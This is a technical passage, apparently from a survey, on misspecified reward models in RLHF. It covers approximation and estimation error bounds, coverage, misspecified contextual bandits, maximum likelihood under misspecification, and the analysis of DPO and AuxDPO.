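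Aouad and colleagues looked for that rule. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they train have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The training set contains up to 300,000 comparisons of responses to 1,000 prompts. In one version, they always label the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. In another, they sample the labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reverses 33.6% of them. The gold model therefore matches only 66.4% of these noisy labels, even though it is the true reward by construction.

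They tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached across different numbers of candidates. With $N$ comparisons, this peak was roughly a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log N}$. For the smallest model without label noise, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt N$. A formula with $\log N$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. If $\sqrt{\log N}$ is right, improving on the result at 300,000 comparisons by as much as the peak rose between 600 and 300,000 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons in total.

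A developer might take such slow progress as a sign that the class leaves out the true reward. But the theory of Aouad and colleagues predicts it without any restriction on the class. They assume that each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a fraction $\rho$ of responses suits any given prompt. However the learner uses the comparisons, its gain over the starting policy is at most

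$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2\rho N)} .$$

This is because $N$ comparisons involve at most $2N$ responses, of which about $2\rho N$ suit the prompt, and the expected maximum of $k$ normal variables grows only like $\sqrt{2\log k}$. Their formula therefore fits the experiment without assuming misspecification, even though a 70-billion-parameter model's reward is very unlikely to lie exactly in the reward class of a model with at most 4 billion parameters.

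A developer could isolate class failure by running the simulation twice on the same pairs, with labels from a different network each time. The first network would have the same architecture as the reward model and weights within its norm bound, so the class contains the true reward by construction. If training fails to recover that reward, the cause is the data or the optimiser. Pukdee and colleagues' 16-item experiment included a test of this type. The second network would be larger. If the reward model recovers the first target but not the second, class failure becomes more likely, although the second target may simply be harder to learn.

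Simulations with neural annotators are also biased towards realizability, because a transformer can't label data according to a preference that no transformer can compute. Labels from a program that runs code, or tracks the ball in a shell game, would be a stricter test. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise warns that better scores from a learned reference are not independent evidence about human preferences.

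Its experiments also suggest that the choice of test responses matters. With one fixed reward model that writes its reasoning before judging, an 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest rating around training step 130 and then declined. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run. The paper doesn't identify the cause, but larger policies may find a reward model's weaknesses sooner. If so, a developer who tests a reward model only on responses from a small policy may miss errors that a larger one would exploit.

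### Why no check confirms exact membership

A reward model could pass every check above even if the true reward lay just outside its class. Suppose the closest function in the class gets every reward difference wrong by 0.001. When preferences are nearly even, each comparison favours the true reward over that function by only about $1.25\times10^{-7}$ nats on average. Even if the developer knew both functions in advance, the results of 8 million comparisons would typically be less than three times as likely under the true reward as under the other function.

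An error this small would rarely matter. But two rewards can also agree on every kind of response in the data and differ greatly on other responses, and no number of comparisons of the same kind can distinguish them. Exact realizability requires equality on those other responses too, and an optimised policy may produce them even though they don't appear in the data.

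## Carrying approximation error through to the policy

If $r^*$ lies slightly outside the class (approximate realizability), a guarantee can still hold, but it gains a term for the distance between $r^*$ and the class. The size of this term depends on how we measure the distance and how far the policy moves from the data.

### Splitting the error

Let $L(r)$ be the expected log-likelihood of a reward $r$ on one new comparison, and let $\bar r$ be the best-fit reward, the function in $\mathcal R$ with the largest $L$. Luo and colleagues compare the fitted reward $\hat r$ with $r^*$ by going through $\bar r$:

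$$\begin{aligned}L(r^*)-L(\hat r)={}&\big[L(r^*)-L(\bar r)\big]+\big[L(\bar r)-\tfrac1N L_N(\bar r)\big]\\&+\tfrac1N\big[L_N(\bar r)-L_N(\hat r)\big]+\big[\tfrac1N L_N(\hat r)-L(\hat r)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The third bracket is at most zero, because $\hat r$ has the highest likelihood in the class on this sample and $\bar r$ is in the class. The second and fourth brackets each compare an expected value with a sample average for the same function, so neither can exceed the largest such gap over the class. This leaves

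$$L(r^*)-L(\hat r)\;\le\;\underbrace{2\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\big|L(r)-\tfrac1N L_N(r)\big|}_{\text{estimation error}}\;+\;\underbrace{L(r^*)-L(\bar r)}_{\text{approximation error}} .$$

The earlier proof used $L_N(\hat r)\ge L_N(r^*)$, which can fail when $r^*$ is outside the class. The inequality $L_N(\hat r)\ge L_N(\bar r)$ holds whenever training finds the maximum. Luo and colleagues state the result for feed-forward ReLU networks, but the derivation uses nothing specific to them, so the result also holds for transformers.

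In the three-response example, the approximation error is the 0.074 nats per comparison calculated earlier. It is much smaller for a class that nearly contains $r^*$. If some reward in the class matches every true reward difference to within $\varepsilon$, the approximation error is at most $\varepsilon^2/8$, because the expected log-likelihood is flat at its maximum and its curvature never exceeds 1/4. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 0.00125 nats. Luo and colleagues use a bound that is linear in this distance, so it is looser when the distance is small.

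Their estimation error shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt N$, whereas the bound under realizability shrank like $1/N$. We can recover the faster rate by using $\bar r$ in Zhan and colleagues' argument. The troublesome term, $\frac1N\big(L_N(r^*)-L_N(\hat r)\big)$, is at most $\frac1N\big(L_N(r^*)-L_N(\bar r)\big)$, which approaches the approximation error as $N$ grows. With unlimited data, the average squared error in preference probabilities is then at most the constant $c$ times the approximation error.

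### Which distance matters

Both terms are averages over the training data, but the policy may give responses that were rare in that data. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 possible responses, all equally common in the data, and a reward scores every response correctly except one, which it overrates by 1. Its error is $e=r-r^*$, and $\mu$ is the data distribution.

| Norm | Formula | Distance in the example |
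|---|---|---|
| Worst case | $\max_{x,a}\lvert e(x,a)\rvert$ | 1 |
| Average over training data | $\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu[e^2]}$ | 0.01 |
| Average over the policy's responses | $\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[e^2]}$ | 1 if the policy always gives that response, 0 if it never does |

To see which of these limits the harm, let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy, let $\hat\pi$ choose the response with the highest fitted reward, and let $\pi^*$ choose the one with the highest true reward. Since $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ when $\hat r$ is the judge,

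$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r^*-\hat r]+\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*].$$

The loss comes from underrating the best responses and overrating the ones the policy gives. If $\hat r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $r^*$ everywhere, the loss is at most $2\varepsilon$, no matter which responses the data covered.

A Kullback–Leibler penalty can further reduce the loss in value caused by approximation error. If we include the penalty in the value of both policies, a worst-case error of $\varepsilon$ causes a loss of at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, this bound is 0.0125, compared with $2\varepsilon=0.1$ without the penalty. The bound with the penalty is smaller only when $\varepsilon<4\beta$.

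These bounds require the fitted reward to be close to $r^*$, but it may be far from $r^*$ even when another function in the class is close. In the length example, a model that scores all three responses 0.5 is within 0.5 of the true rewards 0, 1 and 0. But if the data compare only short with medium, training approaches $\theta=1$. Shifted by the constant that best fits those two responses, the scores are 0, 1 and 2, so the error on the long response is 2 even though the approximation error averaged over these data is zero.

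Approximation theorems for neural networks often bound only the average error. Luo and colleagues use one from Jiao and colleagues that allows large errors on an arbitrarily small set of prompts. That set could contain every actual text, as with the theorem of Yun and colleagues.

Luo and colleagues also give an example in which a large reward error barely changes the average likelihood. The data contain equal numbers of comparisons between responses 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, but only one between 3 and 4. If $\hat r$ overrates response 4 by 3 points, that comparison adds only about 0.0009 to the mean squared error in reward differences over 10,001 comparisons. If the developer collects more comparisons of the first two pairs but none of 3 with 4, the factor that converts likelihood error into error over all four responses grows in proportion to $N$, so the extra data don't improve the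 bound on the reward error.

Latham and Moharrami give two bounds on the reward error for a linear head. One covers the worst response. The other uses the policy's average feature vector, so it is smaller when errors on different responses cancel. Both cover only estimation error. Their policy guarantee also applies to other bounded reward models, given a uniform bound on the reward error. For a misspecified neural reward model, that would mean bounding the worst-case distance from $\hat r$ to $r^*$. A low held-out loss doesn't bound that distance, and neither does a theorem that bounds only the average approximation error.

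### How coverage multiplies the distance

Without a worst-case bound, one can combine a data average with coverage. Jiang does this for a learner that observes noisy rewards instead of comparisons. It fits $\hat r$ by least squares and then gives the response with the highest fitted reward. Let $\epsilon_{\text{est}}$ bound how far the expected squared loss of $\hat r$ exceeds the lowest in the class, and let

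$$\epsilon_{\text{approx}}=\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}\mathbb E_\mu\big[(r-r^*)^2\big].$$

If the data policy gives every response a probability of at least $1/C$, then

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;V(\pi^*)-2\sqrt{C\,(\epsilon_{\text{est}}+\epsilon_{\text{approx}})} .$$

The proof starts from the two-term inequality above. The square of each term is at most the mean squared error under the corresponding policy, which is at most $C$ times the mean squared error on the data. For least squares, the mean squared error of $\hat r$ on the data equals its expected loss minus that of $r^*$, which is at most $\epsilon_{\text{est}}+\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$.

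Jiang's $C$ is a ratio of probabilities, so it corresponds to $C^2$ in the earlier bound by Zhan and colleagues. The proof needs only that neither policy gives any response more than $C$ times its probability in the data. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is enough data to ignore $\epsilon_{\text{est}}$:

| $C$ | Bound on loss if $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{approx}}}=0.01$ | Bound on loss if $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{approx}}}=0.05$ | $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{approx}}}$ needed for a loss of at most 0.1 |
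|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 3.2 | 0.0016 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 15 | 0.0003 |

A bound of 1 or more is uninformative here, since no policy can lose more than the whole range. The last row uses the largest ratio that a Kullback–Leibler penalty with $\beta=0.1$ allows when the data come from the reference policy. The same proof applies to that case if both values include the penalty.

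When $C$ is large, the loss can be large even if the typical error on the data is small, so the dependence on $C$ is not just a weakness of the proof. In the example with 10,000 responses, $C$ is 10,000 and the typical error is 0.01, so the bound is 2. The actual loss can be 0.99 if the overrated response has a true reward of 0 and a score of 1, while the best response has a true reward and score of 0.99.

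For comparisons, the logistic curve adds another factor. Let $A$ be the total excess from the split above, estimation plus approximation, in nats. The mean squared error in reward differences is then at most $2\kappa A$. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution, the variance of the reward error within a prompt is half of that on average, and Jiang's argument gives a loss of at most

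$$2\sqrt{C\,\kappa\,A} .$$

With reward differences of up to 4, $\kappa$ is about 57. An excess of 0.001 nats with $C=10$ then allows a loss of about 1.5. That excess is hard to detect because the standard error of the average log loss over 10,000 held-out comparisons is around 0.004 nats, so a reward model can look almost perfect on held-out data while this bound still allows a serious loss.

### When the policy gathers its own data

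An online learner can observe its own policy's responses, so it doesn't depend on the coverage of an old dataset. But misspecification can also misdirect its exploration. The main results concern contextual bandits, where in each round the learner sees a prompt, gives a response and observes a noisy reward. Applying these results to comparisons would introduce $\kappa$ again.

Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, give an algorithm for rewards that are within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function of $d$ features. Its total regret over $T$ rounds is of order

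$$d\sqrt T+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T ,$$

up to logarithms. The first term is the usual price of learning a linear reward, and it becomes negligible per round as $T$ grows. The second adds $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ to every round. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the 4,096 features of the earlier reward head, that is $0.01\times64=0.64$ per round, on a scale from $-1$ to 1. With constants and logarithms ignored, this term becomes the larger one after about 41 million rounds, and further rounds then do little to lower the average regret.

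Foster and colleagues report that Lattimore and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order in 2020. An example shows where the loss comes from. In 4,096 dimensions, the coordinate axes and the scaled rows of a Hadamard matrix give 8,192 unit vectors, and the inner product of any two is between $-1/64$ and $1/64$. Let these be the features of 8,192 responses, and let one response, with features $\phi^*$, have a true reward of 0.64 while all the others have a reward of 0. The linear function $0.64\,\langle\phi^*,\phi\rangle$ is exact at the good response and off by at most $0.64/64=0.01$ at the others, so the class comes within 0.01 of the true reward. But the learner finds out only that a wrong response is wrong when it tries one, so it has to try about half of the responses on average, and it loses 0.64 in reward on each wrong one.

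The learner stops losing reward once it finds the good response, so the loss lasts many rounds only if there are many responses. With a million responses, the same construction works for a true reward of 0.08, which is eight times $\varepsilon$ instead of 64 times. A true reward whose good responses follow the features more closely would be easier to learn. The lower bound is for the worst case, so a reward model for language may lose less.

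Approximation error adds less regret if the learner chooses among only a few responses. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) notes that the added regret must grow as $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$ when the number of responses $K$ is much larger than $d$. It proves that the SquareCB algorithm adds at most order $\varepsilon\sqrt K\,T$. For 16 candidate responses and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 0.04 per round, or 0.2 with the theorem's constant of 5. This regret is measured against the best policy that chooses among those 16 candidates, which may all be poor.

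SquareCB uses a regression method to predict the reward of each response. A response whose prediction falls short of the best one by a gap $g$ gets probability $1/(K+\gamma g)$, and the best one gets the remaining probability. With $K=16$ and $\gamma=100$, a response predicted to be 0.1 worse gets about 4%, and one predicted to be 0.5 worse gets 1.5%. If $e$ is the typical prediction error on the responses the algorithm gives, its regret per round is at most about

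$$\frac K\gamma+\frac{\gamma e^2}{4} .$$

The first term is the regret from exploring, and the second is the regret from wrong predictions. Choosing $\gamma=2\sqrt K/e$ makes the sum $\sqrt K\,e$. Under misspecification, $e$ isn't guaranteed to fall below about $\varepsilon$, so regret of about $\varepsilon\sqrt K$ can remain. Foster and colleagues use a different exploration rule that reduces the first term to $d/\gamma$ when rewards are nearly linear in $d$ features, and the same calculation then gives $\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

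The $\sqrt K$ result holds for any class, including neural networks, and requires no bound on the eluder dimension. Foster and Rakhlin call it the first such result they know of for arbitrary classes. The size of the class still matters because it determines how quickly the regression method learns. The method must also predict nearly as well as the best function in the class on any sequence of responses, which is not guaranteed for a transformer trained by gradient descent.

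Annotators usually label comparisons in large batches, so the learner can't update after each one. Chan, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits*, show that for classes with a bounded eluder dimension, learning in batches does almost as well as updating after every label, apart from an initial period. They also allow $r^*$ to be $\varepsilon$ away from the class in the worst-case norm, but they caution that their guarantees are vacuous unless $\varepsilon$ is suitably small.

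### When nobody knows the distance

The best $\gamma$ depends on $\varepsilon$, which a developer is unlikely to know. The algorithm relies too much on its predictions if $\gamma$ is too large and explores more than necessary if it is too small.

Foster and colleagues solve this by running several copies of the algorithm, each tuned to a different distance. For a million rounds there are 13 copies, tuned to $e^{-1}, e^{-2}, \dots, e^{-13}$ (about 0.37 to 0.000002). Unless the true distance is negligibly small, one copy is tuned to within a factor of $e$ of it. A master algorithm chooses which copy to use in each round and shifts probability towards copies that do well.

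A copy that the master rarely chooses gets little data and learns slowly, which could invalidate the regret guarantee. The master's own regret bound contains a negative term that cancels the resulting increase in regret. This cancellation doesn't require knowing $\varepsilon$, because rare use increases only the learning term of a copy's regret, not the misspecification term. The combined algorithm achieves the regret above, up to logarithmic factors, without taking $\varepsilon$ as input, but its regret still includes $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per round.

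The analysis also measures approximation error in a milder norm than the worst case. It takes the largest error among the responses available in each round, then the root mean square of those errors over the rounds. If the best linear function is off by 1 on one prompt in 10,000 and exact on the rest, the worst-case error is 1 but the root mean square is 0.01. Rare prompts that the linear function fits badly therefore do less harm than a worst-case analysis suggests.

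Another approach is to compare the learner with the best policy in a given class. Foster and colleagues describe agnostic algorithms that have guarantees of this kind and assume nothing about the reward. The guarantees have no approximation term, but they don't establish how good that best policy is. The algorithms also require solving a classification problem that, as Foster and Rakhlin point out, is intractable even for simple classes.

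### What counts as the input

Jiang objects that approximation error is not well defined until someone decides what counts as the input. In his example, two contexts, A and B, are equally likely. The only action earns 1 in A and 0 in B, and the class contains only the function that always predicts 0.5. An analyst can include the context in the input, or ignore it and treat the reward as a coin flip.

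| | Context is part of the input | Context is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ | 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed value, with $C=1$ and $\epsilon_{\text{est}}=0$ | $0.5-2\sqrt{0.25}=-0.5$ | 0.5 |

The algorithm, data and policy are the same in both columns, and the policy earns 0.5 on average, but the first guarantee is lower than any reward the learner could receive. The difference can't come from a stronger competitor, because there is only one action and the optimal value is 0.5 in both columns.

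A similar choice arises when a developer cuts long responses to 1,000 tokens before scoring them. If the input is the full response, two responses with the same first 1,000 tokens can have different true rewards, in which case the class does not contain $r^*$. If the input is the shortened text, $r^*$ is the average true reward over the possible endings, which the class may contain. Defining the input as whatever the reward model receives is a natural reply to Jiang, but it makes $r^*$ depend on the policy that writes the endings, so a reward that is correct for the training data may be wrong for a policy whose endings are worse.

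Jiang's repair addresses this by requiring averages to be right for every relevant policy. Suppose the class contains a function $f^*$ with two properties. First, for the policy that is greedy under any reward in the class, the average of $f^*$ over the policy's responses equals the average true reward. Second, for every $f$ in the class,

$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[(f-y)^2\big]-\mathbb E_\mu\big[(f^*-y)^2\big]=\mathbb E_\mu\big[(f-f^*)^2\big],$$

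where $y$ is the observed reward. With a matching coverage condition, Jiang proves that

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;V(\pi_{f^*})-2\sqrt{C\,\epsilon_{\text{est}}} ,$$

where $\pi_{f^*}$ is the greedy policy for $f^*$. In the two-context example, the constant 0.5 has both properties, so the guarantee is 0.5 under either description.

The second property ensures that least squares can find $f^*$. Suppose the reward is always 0.5 in both contexts, A and B, and the class contains two functions. One predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, which is right on average. The other predicts 0.6 in both, which is 0.1 too high. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, so least squares chooses the second function however much data there is.

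Realizability under any choice of input implies both properties, so Jiang's assumption is weaker. He proves that when it holds and $\epsilon_{\text{est}}$ is at most half of $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$, the new bound is at least as tight as the old one. He leaves open the general question of how to extend the new bound to classes that satisfy the properties only approximately.

The new bound has no approximation term, but it compares the learned policy with $\pi_{f^*}$ instead of $\pi^*$. In the length example, the observed rewards are 0, 1 and 0 for short, medium and long responses, with equal amounts of data on each. The class contains the scores $-\theta$, 0 and $\theta$, and ties go to the long response. Every greedy policy therefore gives the short or the long response. A score of 0 is right for both, so the function with $\theta=0$ has the first property. It also has the second, because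 its only error is on the medium response, which every function in the class scores 0. With unlimited data, the old bound guarantees a value of $1-2\sqrt{3\times\tfrac13}=-1$ and the new one guarantees 0. The new guarantee is better, but it is still below the value of 1 that $\pi^*$ achieves with the medium response, which $\pi_{f^*}$ never gives.

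## Finding the bias of a reward model fitted in the wrong class

With unlimited data, training approaches the best-fit reward $\bar r$, which isn't necessarily the function in the class nearest to $r^*$. The bias is the difference between $\bar r$ and $r^*$. More comparisons of the same kind don't remove it, and it can make a policy worse than the approximation error alone would suggest.

### What maximum likelihood approaches

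The classic analysis of this problem is by White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. He showed that when the truth lies outside the model, the maximum-likelihood estimate still converges to a definite limit, which may or may not be right for the quantities the analyst cares about. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives a short derivation. Let $g$ be the true distribution of an observation and $f_\theta$ the model's. Then

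$$\mathbb E_g[\log f_\theta]=\mathbb E_g[\log g]-\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f_\theta).$$

As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood approaches the left side. The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\theta$, so maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model. The argument needs some regularity conditions and a unique minimum.

A reward model doesn't try to predict which pairs of responses appear, only their labels. If the pairs come from a sampling distribution $\mu$, White's result therefore gives the limit that Pukdee and colleagues prove for preference data:

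$$\bar r_\mu=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb E_{(x,a,a')\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r^*}(a\succ a'\mid x)\,\big\|\,P_r(a\succ a'\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

If $r^*$ is in the class, training recovers it under any $\mu$ that compares enough responses. If $r^*$ is outside the class, two developers with the same network, the same annotators and unlimited data can end up with different rewards because they compared different pairs. If several rewards reach the minimum, the optimiser determines which one training returns.

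### Three responses and one feature

Suppose responses A, B and C to one prompt have features 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards 0, 2 and 1. The model's score is $\theta$ times the feature, so the three scores are $0$, $\theta$ and $2\theta$. B is the best response, but no value of $\theta$ gives it a higher score than both A and C.

Let a share $w$ of the comparisons be A against B, and the rest B against C. Annotators prefer B to A with probability $\sigma(2)=0.881$, and C to B with probability $\sigma(-1)=0.269$. The model has to give both events the same probability, $\sigma(\theta)$, because the features differ by 1 in both kinds of pair. The best fit is the weighted average:

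$$\sigma(\theta)=0.881\,w+0.269\,(1-w).$$

This equals one half at $w=0.378$. Below that share, $\theta$ is negative and the model picks A, which loses 2 compared with B. Above it, the model picks C, which loses 1.

| Share $w$ of A–B pairs | Fitted $\theta$ | Response picked | Reward lost | Largest reward error, after the best shift | Log loss above the noise floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
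| 0 | −1.00 | A | 2 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.85 | A | 2 | 1.42 | 0.039 |
| 0.2 | −0.44 | A | 2 | 1.22 | 0.131 |
| 0.578 | 0.50 | C | 1 | 0.75 | 0.206 |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | C | 1 | 1.07 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 2.00 | C | 1 | 1.50 | 0 |

The worst-case approximation error $\varepsilon$ is 0.75. The nearest function has $\theta=0.5$ and a shift of 0.75, which gives scores of 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. A policy that follows this function loses 1, which is within the earlier bound of $2\varepsilon = 1.5$. A policy that follows the fitted model loses 2 whenever $w$ is below 0.378. This loss can exceed 1.5 because the bound is for the nearest function, and training on these pairs doesn't return that function.

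The last column shows that a lower held-out loss does not guarantee a better choice of response. At both ends of the table, the data contain only one kind of pair, and the model fits it perfectly. With 5% A–B pairs, the model's loss is only 0.039 nats above the noise floor, yet the model picks the worst response. With 57.8%, that gap is about five times as large, but the model picks a better response.

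A developer could also collect comparisons of A with C. Annotators prefer C in 73% of these, which pushes $\theta$ up. If the data contain only A–C and B–C pairs, the model picks C when more than a third of the comparisons are A–C. No mixture of pairs makes the model pick B; it would need another feature to do that, such as the square of the first.

### A precise estimate of the wrong reward

With $w=0.3$ and 10,000 comparisons, the fitted $\theta$ is about −0.19 and its standard error is about 0.02. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.23 to −0.15, excludes every $\theta$ for which the model would pick C. A million comparisons would make the interval ten times narrower around the same value.

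This is typical. In a review of White's book on the subject, the statistician Cosma Shalizi notes that estimates often stay approximately normal even under quite ugly misspecification. What can change is their variance. Let $z$ be the derivative of one comparison's log-likelihood with respect to $\theta$, and $z'$ the derivative of $z$. The Stanford notes show that the variance of the estimate approaches

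$$\frac1N\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{\big(\mathbb E[z']\big)^2},$$

with both quantities evaluated at the best fit. If the model is correct, $\mathrm{Var}(z)=-\mathbb E[z']$ and the formula reduces to the textbook one. In general the two differ under misspecification, and White warns that the standard tests are then invalid. The formula above corrects the width of the interval but not its centre.

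White also builds tests for misspecification from these quantities. A natural check is whether $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ and $-\mathbb E[z']$ agree. If the kind of pair is drawn at random each time, they agree exactly in the example for every $w$, because the model correctly predicts how often the response with the larger feature wins overall. It is wrong only about how that rate differs between the two kinds of pair. If all three pairs are equally common, the two quantities are 0.427 and 0.439, which would be hard to tell apart in a small sample. Comparing predicted and actual win rates for each kind of pair would reveal the problem with much less data.

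### Direct preference optimisation as a projection

DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy implies a reward, so the same reasoning applies to its implicit class. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that the DPO solution minimises the same divergence over that class, with each pair of responses weighted by the number of times the data compare it. They describe this as a projection of $r^*$ onto the surface of rewards that the policy can express. (They call the divergence "reverse", but the truth is its first argument, as in White's result.)

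Their main example has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a one-parameter policy that gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy is uniform, so the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, up to an additive constant. Up to relabelling, this is the A, B, C example with every true reward multiplied by −1. The worst-case approximation error is again 0.75, but this time the class can rank the best response first, when $\theta$ is negative.

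Whether DPO does so depends on the comparison counts. If most comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, fitting the annotators' preference for response 1 over response 3 makes $\theta$ positive. The policy then favours response 1 and makes response 2, the best one, less likely than under the reference policy, so the average true reward falls.

Gopalan and colleagues call this preference reversal, and it happens with unlimited data from a perfect Bradley–Terry model and exact minimisation of the loss. Poor coverage doesn't explain it either, since the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third. They also computed the fits for particular counts:

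| Method | Average true reward with 50 comparisons of 1 and 3, and 5 of each other pair | Average true reward with 10 comparisons of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.895 | 1.17 |
| IPO, a variant of DPO | 0.969 | 1.03 |
| AuxDPO, their remedy | 1.199 | 1.20 |

They contrast this with two-stage RLHF, which can't lower the average true reward on any policy class if its first stage learns $r^*$ accurately. The reference policy is always an option, so a policy that incurs a divergence penalty is chosen only if its reward is at least as high. But this again assumes realizability, now for the reward model. A reward model with a single feature coded 1, −1 and 0 for the three responses would make the same error in the first stage, and the second stage would then optimise the wrong reward.

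### How AuxDPO works

The remedy relies on the fact that a policy with few parameters ignores much of the reward. When $\beta$ is large, the best policy stays close to the reference policy, and it depends on a reward $r$ only through the average

$$\mathbb E_{x,\;a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\big].$$

Two rewards with the same average lead to the same policy. AuxDPO therefore adds an adjustable offset $\delta(x,a)$ to each response's implicit reward and constrains the offsets to leave this average unchanged. The offsets can then account for the part of $r^*$ that the policy can't represent, without changing which policy is best.

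In the example with $\beta=1$, the requirement reduces to $\delta_1=\delta_2$. The true rewards split into

$$(1,\,2,\,0)=(-0.5,\;0.5,\;0)+(1.5,\;1.5,\;0),$$

where the first vector is the implicit reward at $\theta=-0.5$ and the second is the offsets. This fits every pair exactly, so the counts no longer matter, and AuxDPO returns $\theta=-0.5$ for both sets of counts in the table.

The theorem behind this applies to large $\beta$. The DPO fits that Gopalan and colleagues report match $\beta=1$, where the approximation is rough. At that value, the policy with the highest penalised true reward has a $\theta$ of about −1.0 and an average reward of 1.42. AuxDPO moves $\theta$ in the right direction but only about half as far.

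A language model raises a different difficulty. In practice each response in the dataset has one offset, so $n$ comparisons give $2n$ offsets, and the requirement becomes one equation for each trainable weight. Gopalan and colleagues expect far more weights than comparisons. But with billions of weights, the $2n$ gradients are probably linearly independent, in which case only zero offsets satisfy all the equations and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models they replace the strict requirement with a penalty, apply it batch by batch, and add a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. This version may work well, but the theorem does not cover it.

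The comparison used two test sets. RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with better and worse responses, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage change, relative to the untuned model, in how often the model gave the better response a higher probability. "Same source" means training on 80% of the test set's own data and testing on the rest, and "other source" means training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

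| Model | Test set | Same source: DPO | Same source: AuxDPO | Other source: DPO | Other source: AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |
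| Qwen3, 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, though IPO did slightly better than AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro for the 1-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. When the 8-billion-parameter model wrote out its answers to MMLU-Pro, its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO on UltraFeedback and to 39.3% with AuxDPO.

These gains are large, but they are only indirect evidence about misspecification, because nobody knows $r^*$ for these datasets or whether the policy could express it. In a second, more relevant experiment, Gopalan and colleagues froze different fractions of the network, with 20 random seeds per setting. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when only the last block or a small adapter was trainable, as one would expect if AuxDPO compensates for a restricted class. However, AuxDPO also helped when all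 the weights were trainable, so it may have other benefits, such as acting as a regulariser.

### Two-stage RLHF against DPO

A developer who suspects misspecification could train a separate reward model or use DPO. Shi and colleagues compare the two with unlimited data, in all four combinations of right or wrong reward class and right or wrong policy class. They score each policy by its true reward minus the divergence penalty. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest score.

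| Reward class | Policy class | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Contains $r^*$ | Contains $\pi^*$ | Both reach the optimum |
| Contains $r^*$ | Leaves out $\pi^*$ | RLHF is at least as good |
| Leaves out $r^*$ | Contains $\pi^*$ | DPO is at least as good |
| Leaves out $r^*$ | Leaves out $\pi^*$ | Either can win |

Most of the constructions use three responses, two good ones with the same reward and a bad one with reward 0. The features place the bad response exactly halfway between the good ones, so a model that is linear in these features can raise one good response above the bad one only by lowering the other below it.

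When this restriction applies to the policy, DPO leaves it at the uniform reference because the two good responses pull the parameter equally in opposite directions. RLHF with an accurate reward model favours one of the good responses, since only the average reward matters. With a reward of 12 for the good responses, $\beta=1$ and a bound on how far the policy may move, the uniform policy has a value of 8, and a policy that favours one good response can reach 9.9.

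When the reward model is restricted instead, DPO does better than RLHF. The fitted reward is the same for all three responses, so RLHF keeps the reference policy, while DPO with an unrestricted policy reaches the optimum. For a reward of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, RLHF has a value of 0.67 and DPO has a value of 0.96.

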